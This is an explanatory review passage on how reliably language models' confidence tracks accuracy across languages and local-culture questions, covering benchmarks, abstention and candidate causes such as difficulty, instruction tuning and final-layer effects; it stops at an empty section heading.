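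### Reasoning in English about a question in another language

The language in which a model reasons may matter more than the language of the question. In *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages, using two human-prepared sets of multiple-choice questions. The models reasoned at length before answering. Some methods used token probabilities, while others, including stated confidence, needed only the text of the reply.

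Uncertainty estimates were worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers told the models to reason in English, without changing the questions. Token probabilities gave the best estimates in smaller models, while stated confidence worked best in larger ones. This fits the results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA and suggests that tests of small models may underestimate how well stated confidence works in the large closed models that most people use.

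Alfarano and colleagues want models to decline to answer when they should, which depends mainly on discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Better discrimination does not guarantee better calibration. A model that reasons in English might separate its right and wrong Swahili answers more clearly and still be just as overconfident on average.

*Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) found that English prompts made Qwen much more accurate in medium- and low-resource languages, and often better calibrated. Part of the calibration improvement may come from accuracy alone. If an overconfident model gets more answers right and its confidence stays the same, its expected calibration error falls, even though its confidence is no more informative. Translating more of the prompt also sometimes made the model switch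 from a correct answer to a wrong one, especially in low-resource languages.

Alfarano and colleagues conclude that models largely understand questions in low-resource languages but struggle to generate text in them. The GPT-3.5 results offer some support for this. The model replied in English to 19% of the Hindi questions, and 44% of those replies were right, compared with 13% of all its Hindi answers. However, the model may have switched to English more often on easier questions, such as those whose answer was a well-known English name.

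The conclusion may also be too optimistic about comprehension. A model that reasons in English may first translate the question, which could help it understand the question as well as write the answer. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) also documents failures of understanding. In one example, a model's reasoning expressed doubt about the wording of a Swahili maths problem and considered several interpretations, but its final answer was confident and didn't mention the doubt. Many users read only the final answer, so they would miss that warning.

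### Translation and readability

Models' stated confidence is not always too high. Marashian and colleagues asked Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B how confident they were in each word of their own translations from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, without telling the models that the translations were theirs. People had marked the errors in these translations. The researchers asked for a number from 0 to 1 in one version of the prompt. In another, they offered six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which they converted to numbers.

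| ECE for Llama 3 70B | Czech | Hindi | Japanese | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Stated as a label | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Token probability | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The form of the question mattered much more than the language. Labels reduced ECE by about half or more in every language, and calibration was no worse in Hindi than in Czech or Russian. The reliability diagrams for Llama 3 showed mostly underconfidence, rather than the overconfidence seen on factual questions.

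The likely explanation is that most of the words were right. The scores of the study's random baseline imply that only about 1% to 11% of tokens contained an error, so even 80% confidence was often too low. A model could also reach a very low ECE by giving every word 95% confidence. A better test is whether low confidence identifies the errors, and no method did this well. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were justified, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages for each method and model were between 0.10 and 0.17. For Llama 3, the labels scored 0.17 and token probability scored 0.12.

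In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) asked ten open-weight models to rate how difficult texts were to read and to state, from 1 to 9, how confident they were that each rating would match those of human raters. The researchers divided the stated confidence by ten and used the result to weight the model's rating against a traditional readability formula. The combined ratings outperformed the formulas on all 14 sets of texts, which covered six languages, and outperformed the models' own ratings on 11. This is only weak evidence that the stated confidence was informative, because combining two methods can help even when the weights carry no information.

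## Does confidence stay reliable on questions about local cultures?

In tests, models are far more overconfident about local customs, places and history than about well-known facts, even when both sets of questions are in the same language. Culture may not be the cause, because the local questions were also much harder, and models tend to be overconfident on hard questions about any subject.

Translated benchmarks cannot show how a model handles local subjects, because their questions are about facts the original writers chose, many of them Western. People in Thailand also ask about Thai funerals and public offices, which English sources may barely cover. *MSQA* searched for English evidence on its 913 non-English questions and found direct evidence for only 43.

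### Famous and local facts in the same language

*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares general and local facts directly. Its benchmark, KoLasSimpleQA, covers Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. The general questions come from the Wikipedia articles with versions in the most languages, and the local questions come from articles that existed in only one language. In Serbian, for example, one general question is which city the Tampa Bay Buccaneers play in, and one local question is where the Ograđenica monastery is.

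OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions, and native speakers checked them, which left 1,306 general questions and 841 local ones. Twelve models answered each question and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. They also did the same for English translations of the questions.

| Average ECE of 12 models | General questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| In the original language | 13% | 50% |
| Translated into English | 6% | 48% |

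Calibration depended much more on the subject of the question than on its language. Translation halved the calibration error on general questions but reduced it by only two points on local ones, and most of that improvement came from the two Llama models. Jiang and colleagues do not report ECE for each language, so their results can't show whether it was higher in Thai than in Russian, for example.

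Average accuracy in the original languages fell from 73% on general questions to 20% on local ones. Average confidence seems to have fallen much less, from about 86% to about 70%. These confidence figures are the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which equals average confidence only if the models were overconfident at every confidence level, as seems likely on the local questions. The smallest Qwen model may not have become less confident at all. Its accuracy fell from 42% to 10% and its ECE rose from 38% to 71%, so the sum stayed at about 80%.

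*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found a similar pattern in two newer models. It tested them on TriviaQA in English, the same kind of questions translated into Marathi (a language of western India), and separate Marathi questions about local subjects. The ECEs below are for the confidence the models stated before solving each question.

| ECE | General, English | General, Marathi | Local, Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
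| GPT-5.4 | 19.5% | 20.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.1% | 12.2% | 37.8% |

Switching to Marathi raised ECE by one point for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude, while switching to local subjects raised it by more than 20 points for both. The models' confidence was also almost useless for deciding which local answers to check, with an AUROC of 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.56 for Claude. The low AUROCs are stronger evidence of a problem than the ECEs, because AUROC doesn't automatically get worse when accuracy falls. However, if nearly all the local questions were obscure, the models had few easy questions to separate from the hard ones.

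### Reasoning models were less overconfident

Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models, five of which reason at length before answering. Those five were all among the six best calibrated overall. Accurate models have an advantage in overall averages, so it is fairer to compare pairs of models with similar accuracy on the local questions.

| Local questions | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
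|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 51% | about 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 30% | 33% | about 63% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19% | 62% | about 81% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 21% | 43% | about 64% |

The reasoning models answered about as many questions correctly as their counterparts, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was almost 20 points lower. The last column, which adds accuracy and ECE, suggests that this is because they stated lower confidence.

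In one example, QwQ-32B was asked to name a Taiwanese television drama that the screenwriter He Xiaozhong had worked on. Its reasoning listed several titles, included a note that it could not search for the answer, and ended in a guess with a proposed confidence of 50 to 60. The guess was wrong, but the confidence was low enough to give some warning.

Even so, DeepSeek-R1's ECE of 33% is large. The researchers don't report AUROC, so we can't rule out that the reasoning models were less confident about everything, including the answers they got right.

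More reasoning may not help much when the model lacks the fact. The researchers used GPT-4o to split the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into steps and mark each one. When the models failed on general questions, their reasoning had often included a correct idea. This happened much less often with local questions, which suggests that the models lacked the knowledge rather than just choosing the wrong candidate.

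### Confidence above 90%, accuracy below 50%

*MSQA* has 1,064 questions in 11 languages, which native speakers wrote from local sources. One Malay question asks how many times mourners strike a gong at the end of a Murut burial. An English one asks which symbol the ceramics company Wade added to its maker's mark in 1947. The researchers ran each of 21 models on every question five times. The automated judge that marked the answers agreed with human reviewers on 98% of a sample of 600, so the scoring looks more dependable than in some of the tests discussed earlier.

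In the calibration test, models gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. When they stated more than 90% confidence, most were right only 20% to 50% of the time. The paper reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of five models.

| Model | ECE |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.1% |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-Next | 68.2% |

The researchers describe GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated, which is true only in comparison with the other models. Its typical error is 34 points, so an answer given with 85% confidence would be right about half the time.

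GPT-5.2 had a lower ECE than Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it answered 44.5% of the questions in the main test correctly, compared with Gemini's 67.9%. Unless GPT-5.2 was the more accurate of the two in the calibration test, it must have stated much lower confidence than Gemini.

Gemini's ECE of 39.1% seems too high for its score in the main test. Overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of answers that are not right, which was 32.1% in that test, so the remaining seven points or more would have to come from underconfidence. That would be strange in a model the paper describes as overconfident. Gemini was probably less accurate in the calibration test than in the main test. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows a similar gap, scoring 39.0% in the main test but 18.5% in the paper's experiment with web search. If the smaller experiments used harder questions or stricter scoring, the published ECEs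 overstate the calibration error on the full benchmark.

The wording of the prompt may also have affected the results. The prompt described each model as a "multilingual cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge", which could raise its confidence, but also included an instruction not to overstate its knowledge, which could lower it. The paper does not include a neutral prompt for comparison.

### Is it the culture or the difficulty?

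*MSQA* calls its result "cultural overconfidence". Supporting that name would require showing that models are more overconfident about local culture than about other subjects on which they are equally inaccurate, but *MSQA* includes no equally hard questions on other subjects. It also reports each model's ECE only for all 11 languages combined, including English, so the figures don't show that overconfidence was worse outside English.

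The selection of questions may have caused some of the overconfidence. Question writers could try their questions on commercial models before submitting them. The researchers then ran GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao five times on each question. If the models were right in more than three runs, people reviewed the question and could revise it, replace it or change its difficulty label.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If reviewers remove half of the questions it got right, 400 right answers and 200 wrong ones remain. Accuracy is now 67%, but confidence is still 80%, so the model appears overconfident by 13 points. If the reviewers remove three quarters of the questions it got right, accuracy falls to 50% and the apparent overconfidence rises to 30 points. In general, if the original accuracy is a and reviewers keep a share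 k of the questions the model got right and all the ones it got wrong, then

accuracy after screening = ka / (ka + 1 − a)

The model has not changed at all. Its confidence was right for the original questions and is wrong for the selected ones.

This effect is weaker for models that weren't used in the screening, because they don't make all the same mistakes. It also can't explain the five models' ECE ranking, since GPT-5.2 had the lowest ECE despite being closely related to one of the screening models, and Qwen3-Next had the highest without being closely related to any of them. The paper doesn't report how many questions reviewers replaced, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some benchmarks use much stricter filters, such as Scale AI's MultiNRC, a test of reasoning in several languages that includes only questions at least three of five leading models failed.

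KoLasSimpleQA has a related problem, even though it didn't select questions that models got wrong. A subject with a Wikipedia article in only one language is usually obscure as well as local. Many people in Serbia would not know where the Ograđenica monastery is, but most football fans in Florida know where the Buccaneers play. A fair test would compare questions about the monastery with questions about equally obscure facts from Florida.

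In the published results, Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model, got 42% of the general questions about world-famous facts right, with an ECE of 38%. GPT-4o, a strong model, got 34% of the local questions right, with a slightly higher ECE of 43%. This rough comparison suggests that low accuracy is enough to produce large overconfidence, even without local subject matter. That fits the wider finding in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) that overconfidence is greatest on difficult tests.

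A Korean benchmark, *KoSimpleQA* (2025), suggests the same thing. Models often stated nearly 100% confidence in wrong answers, and those with better factual scores usually had lower ECE. Two models specialised in Korean had ECEs of 61.5% and 64.1%, compared with 71.4% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But when a model gives almost every answer nearly 100% confidence, its ECE roughly equals the share of answers it gets wrong. The Korean models may therefore have known more facts without being any better at recognising what they didn't know. Low accuracy could also explain the high ECE that Yeom and colleagues found on questions about Korea.

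Someone who asks about a local custom will often get a confident wrong answer, whether the cause is the culture or the obscurity of the fact. But the two explanations predict different results on other questions. If obscurity is the cause, models should be just as overconfident about obscure American facts, and better calibrated on easy local questions.

### Easier local questions

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested easier local questions in an earlier study, *MLINGCONF*. They translated four English benchmarks of trivia, school maths, common sense and science. They also had GPT-4 write questions about the UK and US, France, China, Japan and Thailand, and kept 857 of these after checking the translations. They called this set LSQA, the same name that Yeom and colleagues use for theirs. Every question appeared in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai.

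They measured confidence with token probabilities, P(True) and stated confidence. On the general questions, calibration was usually best in English and worst in Thai.

| ECE on general questions, average of three methods | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 30% | 30% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 23% | 34% | 34% | 35% |

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in every language, with average AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.71. But its overall level matched accuracy more closely in English.

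Calibration was no worse on the local questions. Llama 3.1's ECE, computed from token probabilities, averaged 27% across the five languages on the local questions and 28% on the general ones. The model answered an average of 56% of the local questions correctly, compared with 14% of those in KoLasSimpleQA. GPT-4 presumably wrote the questions about facts it knew, which are likely to be widely documented. Local subject matter alone is evidently not enough to cause the very large calibration errors found in the later benchmarks, although those benchmarks used stated confidence instead of token probabilities.

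The language of the prompt had a large effect on these easier questions. Llama 3.1 answered 78% of the local questions correctly in its best language, with an ECE of 12%, and 35% in its worst, with an ECE of 41%. Some of this difference could come from scoring, because the researchers marked answers by matching text.

Token probabilities were generally most reliable when the prompt was in the language of the culture, such as Japanese for questions about Japan. Xue and colleagues used this finding in a method that has the model choose the language that fits a question, then prompts it in that language. Accuracy rose to 79% and ECE fell to 10%, only slightly better than using the best single language throughout. However, *Do You Know About My Nation?*, which tested eight models on questions about nine countries, often found that a model answered more accurately in English than in a country's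 main language.

A better test of cultural overconfidence would use local questions from every culture, including English-speaking ones, and translate them both into and out of English. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) provides suitable questions, with 500 locally relevant ones in each of 31 languages and human translations in both directions. Researchers could ask a model for its confidence on these questions, then compare groups of local and non-local questions that it answers with the same accuracy. If the model is still more confident about the local ones, difficulty cannot explain the difference.

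### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *MSQA* counts right answers, wrong answers, and responses that don't commit to an answer. The third group is the benchmark's closest measure of declining, though it includes incomplete answers as well as refusals and statements such as "I don't know".

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
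| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 69.6% |

GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.7, but it also gave twice as many wrong answers. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Opus 4.7 scores higher, 17.8 to 11.9. If it does only half as much harm, GPT-5.5 scores higher, 33.5 to 28.7. Gemini beats both models in both cases because it answered more questions correctly.

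Declining to answer is a good signal of doubt only if the model declines questions it would have got wrong. Opus 4.7 declined 21 percentage points more often than Opus 4.6, and its share of wrong answers was 12.4 points lower, but its share of right answers was also 8.6 points lower. If the two models have roughly the same factual knowledge, about 41% of the extra refusals replaced a right answer. Opus 4.6 was right 58.5% of the time when it answered, so extra refusals made at random would have replaced a right answer about that often. Opus 4.7 was therefore better than chance at declining questions it would have got wrong, but not very precise.

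Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 out of 100 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, but above 60 in French, Portuguese, Korean, Spanish and Indonesian. Judging by the scores, the model seems to have mostly declined to answer in Chinese and Thai, though the paper treats the low scores as a collapse in its coverage of those cultures.

The benchmark's main score, F, combines the share of all questions a model gets right with its accuracy when it answers. This simplifies to

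F = 2 × share right / (1 + share answered)

The paper doesn't report how many questions Opus 4.7 declined in each language. But the F-scores for all 11 languages are consistent with the model's overall totals of right, wrong and declined answers only if it declined at least about 65% of the Chinese and Thai questions combined. If it had answered only 10% of the Chinese questions, for example, its score of 11.3 would mean that it got about 62% of its answers right, close to its average for the whole benchmark.

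Opus 4.6 scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai, so the newer model probably had not lost most of this knowledge. The reason for the refusals is unclear. A refusal is still better for users than a confident wrong answer, but when a model declines most questions in a language, users learn little about which of its possible answers would have been right.

Asking the same question several times may be a more precise signal. *MSQA* collected up to 32 answers to each question and found that models were often sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same question. The paper treats this as a weakness, since a user normally sees only one answer, but the disagreement could also serve as a warning. The paper doesn't report whether consistent answers were more often right.

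### When the right answer depends on the place

All the questions so far have one correct answer, but the answer to "Which side of the road do people drive on?" depends on the country. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) use this example in *Meta-Cultural Competence* to argue that models need to recognise when an answer varies between cultures, even if they don't know every culture's answer.

People drive on the right in about two thirds of countries and on the left in the rest. A model that answers "on the right" with 67% confidence, without knowing the country, would be well calibrated if people asked the question once about every country. But its confidence would have no discrimination, because it would be the same for Kenya, where the answer is wrong, as for the United States, where it is right.

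The correct confidence can also depend on the language of the question. Someone who asks in Japanese which side of the road people drive on probably means in Japan, where they drive on the left, so 67% confidence in "right" would be far too high. Someone who asks in English could easily be American, British or Indian. If a benchmark was translated into Japanese with its American answer key, it may count "left" as wrong, and a model that gives the best answer for Japanese readers will look overconfident.

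It would be better for the model to say that most countries drive on the right and some on the left, which it can state with near certainty, instead of giving a single number. It could also ask which country the user means. Once the user says Kenya, its confidence in "left" should be close to 100%.

Saha and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement based on entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If a model assigns probability p to each possible answer, then

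entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. When the probability is split two thirds to one third between the two sides of the road, entropy is 0.92. The researchers subtract the entropy when the question names a country from the entropy when it doesn't, then average the differences over countries. A positive average means that naming a country makes the model more certain on average, which the researchers expect from a model that has learned how answers vary between countries.

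They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with 25 questions about everyday customs in five countries, all in English.

| | China | India | Iran | Kenya | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in entropy when the question names the country | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.29 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Questions on which entropy fell | 40% | 48% | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 44% | 44% | 44% | 48% | 36% |

Entropy fell on average only for the United States. With 25 questions per country, most of the average changes are too close to zero to mean much. The clearest exception is Iran, where naming the country made the model noticeably less certain.

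The researchers read this as poor awareness of cultural variation, but greater uncertainty about Iran might also be good calibration. If the model defaults to an American answer when the question names no country, and has learned little about Iran, then naming Iran should make it less certain. The model was right on only 44% of the Iranian questions, so high certainty would have been a mistake. Entropy combines uncertainty about which country the user means with uncertainty about what people do there, and naming the country should remove only the first. The fault would then be the model's certainty when no country was named, because it should have spread its probability over several customs.

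### When people in one country disagree

Questions about beliefs and values have no single answer even when they name a country, because people within it disagree. If 60% of people in Peru hold a view, a model could correctly give 60% confidence that a randomly chosen Peruvian holds it, or nearly 100% confidence that most Peruvians do. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the prompt specifies which claim it refers to.

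Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, tested whether models reflect how much people within a country agree. They asked ten models to answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public beliefs, as people from each of ten countries would. They used six prompts per model and compared the resulting 60 sets of answers for each country with those of real respondents.

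Their method comes from anthropology. It measures how closely members of a group agree, and estimates the group's shared answer to each question by giving more weight to members whose answers are typical. The next table shows how often the models' shared answer matched people's, and how much more the models agreed with each other than people did. The researchers divided the countries into a more ethnically diverse group (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the US) and a less diverse one (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands).

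| Topic | Match, more diverse | Match, less diverse | Extra agreement among models, more diverse | Extra agreement among models, less diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +23 points | +12 points |
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +17 points | +18 points |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +20 points | +15 points |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −3 points | −31 points |

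On corruption and religion, the models usually found the majority view but made the country look more united than it was. On science and technology, the models agreed strongly with each other, but their answers mostly did not match people's. On happiness in the less diverse countries, the models agreed with each other much less than people did.

The extra agreement partly reflects the choice of models. Five of the ten were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two of Meta's Llama, and related models are likely to give similar answers. The researchers also set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which removes some of the variation that repeated sampling would show.

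Pothugunta and Lalor did not ask the models for their confidence, so these results don't measure calibration. But the results do suggest that agreement between models is a limited substitute for confidence. If several models gave the same answer about Peruvian attitudes to science, someone who took their agreement as a sign of reliability could become very sure of a view that most Peruvians don't hold.

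## Why does confidence fail to follow accuracy into other languages?

Four explanations are plausible. Questions may become harder in other languages, instruction tuning may inflate confidence, a model's last layer may be biased towards English, or splitting words into more tokens may distort probabilities. Each has some support, but none fits all the results.

### Harder questions

If a model's accuracy falls faster than its confidence as questions get harder, it will be more overconfident in any language it handles badly, even if language has no separate effect. Michael and colleagues found this pattern in English. The 11 models they tested stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Nearly all were underconfident on science questions and reading passages, where they did well, but they tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, an American law school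 entrance exam, where their average accuracy was 58.6%.

Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built LifeEval, which repeats the same kind of question at different levels of difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death, then states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US mortality tables give the real probability. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

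Confidence therefore rose by 46 points while the probability of being right rose by 82. A straight line through these two results gives

confidence ≈ 29% + 0.56 × accuracy

On this line, a model with 80% accuracy is about 6 points underconfident, and one with 50% accuracy is about 7 points overconfident. Switching from a language the model handles well to one it handles poorly could cause the same shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* also found that confidence fell about half as much as accuracy outside English. That study used option probabilities instead of stated confidence, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it shows that difficulty alone could produce a gap of this size.

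Some models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than others. For each extra point of difficulty on LifeEval, overconfidence grew by an average of 0.17 points in the five reasoning models and 0.73 points in the other six. It grew by 0.94 points in Llama 3.1 8B, whose confidence hardly responded to difficulty. On the short factual questions in MKQA, the same model's stated confidence seems to have fallen about a quarter as much as its accuracy outside English. This adjustment was poor, but no worse than its adjustment to harder questions in English.

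Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. In the extreme case, a model that is right 80% of the time in English and 40% in Hausa might report 60% confidence on every question. If it gets equal numbers of questions in both languages, it is perfectly calibrated overall but 20 points underconfident in English and 20 points overconfident in Hausa.

### Comparing languages at equal accuracy

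If difficulty were the whole explanation, a model would be equally well calibrated in any two languages in which it was equally accurate. To test this, a researcher could select harder English questions until the model was as accurate in English as in Swahili, then compare its average confidence in the two languages. The researcher should use other models' results to identify hard questions, because selecting questions that the tested model got wrong would itself make the model look overconfident.

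Zhou and colleagues' tables allow a rougher comparison. On the Belebele reading test, Llama 3.1's accuracy in five languages was within two points of its accuracy in English.

| Llama 3.1 on Belebele | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8% | 4.0% | 0.88 |
| German | 86.8% | 13.4% | 0.72 |
| French | 86.2% | 9.9% | 0.77 |
| Catalan | 86.2% | 9.4% | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | 86.2% | 5.6% | 0.80 |
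| Italian | 86.0% | 7.4% | 0.80 |

Calibration and discrimination were both worse in all five languages than in English. With 400 questions per language, the small difference in ECE between Portuguese and English could be due to chance, but the difference between German and English is too large for that.

Other languages with nearly equal accuracy differ even more in calibration. Llama 3.1 answered between 66.5% and 67.0% of the questions correctly in Japanese, Hindi, Swahili and Icelandic, but its ECE was 29.9% in Japanese, 14.0% in Hindi, 8.1% in Swahili and 5.2% in Icelandic. Difficulty cannot explain why calibration error was almost six times as large in Japanese as in Icelandic.

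Difficulty also predicts the wrong direction for some results. Llama 3.1's accuracy on MMMLU averaged 41% outside English, which would make it about 11 points overconfident on the LifeEval line. Its option probabilities were instead about 7 points too low. Difficulty may therefore explain much of the overconfidence that models state, but something else must also affect their option probabilities.

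### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning could make a model more confident in every language while improving its accuracy only in those it was tuned on. To check this, Huang and colleagues tuned the base models Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three public instruction datasets (Alpaca, OpenHermes and Tulu 3), mainly in high-resource languages. They then tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has about 14,000 four-option questions in each of 42 languages, and on MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question and covers 29 languages.

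The largest effect was in Gemma, where tuning on OpenHermes raised average ECE on GlobalMMLU from 5.1% to 31.7%, while accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2%. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, ECE rose from 6.8% to 24.0%, while accuracy rose by only two points, from 27.6% to 29.6%. Gemma became much more certain in Yoruba than this small gain justified, as the entropy of its option probabilities fell from 1.80 to 1.30, where 2 would mean equal probability for all four options.

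Tuning did not always worsen calibration, although the paper describes it as worse in all languages afterward. Llama's ECE in Yoruba barely changed with OpenHermes, from 5.2% to 5.4%. Mistral's fell from 6.9% to 5.6% with Tulu 3, and its accuracy rose by almost five points.

Mistral's average ECE on MMLU-ProX fell from 15.0% to 13.2% after tuning on OpenHermes and to 12.9% after tuning on Tulu 3. This would be another exception, but it may be an error in the averages, which do not fit the paper's tables for individual languages. In 15 of the languages, from Afrikaans to Marathi, the base model's ECE was never above 10.5%, and tuning on OpenHermes raised it in 14 of them.

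A bigger problem for this explanation is that tuning damaged calibration in English too.

| ECE on GlobalMMLU | Base model: English | Base model: all languages | Tuned on OpenHermes: English | Tuned on OpenHermes: all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 5.1% | 31.1% | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 2.3% | 7.4% | 7.1% |

Tuning raised ECE more in English than on average across languages in eight of the nine combinations of model and tuning data, and more in English than in Yoruba in all nine. It raised ECE more in some languages, such as Hindi, where Gemma's reached 41.7% with OpenHermes. But on average, tuning made the models overconfident in every language instead of opening a gap between English and the others.

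The base version of Llama 3.1 was almost equally well calibrated in English and on average across all languages, and so were the versions that Huang and colleagues tuned on OpenHermes. This makes the large gap that Zhou and colleagues measured in Meta's assistant version harder to explain. Meta's assistant training was much more extensive and may have had effects that a short round of tuning does not. The two studies also calculated confidence differently, one from option letters and the other from the predictability of whole answers, which may explain part of the difference.

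Huang and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model's internal representations less varied, which earlier research linked to worse calibration. Their experiment does not test this.

### How label smoothing limits overconfidence

Ordinary training rewards a model for moving the probability of the correct answer as close to 100% as possible. Label smoothing gives it a less extreme target. If there are K possible labels and the smoothing rate is β, the target probabilities are

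correct label: 1 − β + β/K

each other label: β/K

With four labels and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the correct label and 2.5% for each of the others. Training then minimises

loss = −Σ qₖ log pₖ

where qₖ is the target probability of label k and pₖ is the probability the model assigns to it. The loss is lowest when the two match. In this example it is 0.35 (using natural logarithms) if the model assigns exactly the target probabilities, and 0.69 if it assigns 99.97% to the correct label and 0.01% to each of the others. Extra certainty now costs the model something, even when it is right. When a model is learning to generate text, the labels are all the tokens in its vocabulary, so K is very large and the target for the correct token is close to 90%.

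A smoothing rate of 0.1 reduced average ECE on GlobalMMLU in all nine combinations, and accuracy hardly changed. For Gemma tuned on OpenHermes, ECE fell from 31.7% to 4.4%. In Yoruba it fell from 24.0% to 6.5%, although the researchers added no Yoruba data. The benefit was smaller with Alpaca, where Gemma's average ECE fell only from 24.2% to 17.0% and its ECE in Yoruba rose slightly. Too much smoothing can also reduce accuracy. When Huang and colleagues raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 for Mistral with Alpaca, its accuracy in English fell from 55.1% to 46.9%.

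With smoothing, Gemma spread its probability almost evenly over the four options in Yoruba, with an entropy of 1.84 out of a maximum of 2. Near-even probabilities give a low error when accuracy is only 29%, so the low error is not evidence that Gemma had learned which of its answers were right. The paper does not report AUROC, so its results cannot show whether smoothing improved discrimination in any language.

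### Reading confidence from earlier layers

A model might also lose useful information about its own accuracy just before it answers. Language models process text through a stack of layers (Llama 3.1 8B has 32), and each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. Normally, the model uses only the last layer's vector to predict the next token. It multiplies this vector by a grid of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities.

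Zhou and colleagues applied this final step to the vectors from earlier layers as well. If hₗ is the vector after layer l and W is the grid of weights, then

scores at layer l = W hₗ

probability of a token = e^(its score) / Σ e^(each token's score)

They kept the model's normal answer and recorded the probability each layer assigned to it. Accuracy was therefore the same for every layer, so any difference in ECE came from confidence.

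On MMMLU, Llama 3.1's expected calibration error (ECE) in English fell in the later layers and was lowest at the last one. In many other languages, it was lowest at layer 24 or later, then rose again by the last layer. Using layer 29 instead of the last layer reduced ECE by more than 13 points in German and 16 in Hindi, but increased it slightly in English. A similar pattern appeared in the other model families and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which has 80 layers.

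The pattern was less consistent when Llama 3.1 wrote out solutions to school maths problems. When the researchers measured confidence by average token probability, ECE was lowest at the last layer in English and one or two layers earlier in the other seven languages. When they used the gap between the two most likely tokens, English was also better calibrated at an earlier layer, where its ECE fell from 18.0% to 11.9%. The results cover only 100 problems per language, and the researchers picked the best layer using those same problems, which exaggerates the improvement.

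Part of the pattern may arise simply because confidence in the eventual answer is usually low in early layers and builds up later. If it ends up too high, it must have passed the model's accuracy along the way, and ECE is likely to be low near that point. The lower the accuracy, the earlier this happens. In Bengali, where Llama 3.1 solved only 18% of the maths problems, ECE was 66.0% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. The low ECE at layer 23 doesn't necessarily mean that the layer contains special information about which Bengali answers were right.

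AUROC is a better test because it ignores the average level of confidence. On separate MMMLU questions, Zhou and colleagues used a single intermediate layer for all languages. Average AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.71 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.65 to 0.85 for its 70-billion-parameter version. Aya's ECE improved from 24.4% to 17.6%, but its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.67. Llama's earlier layers therefore seem to separate right answers from wrong ones better than its last layer does, while Aya's mainly reduce its excess confidence.

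### Does the last layer specialise in English?

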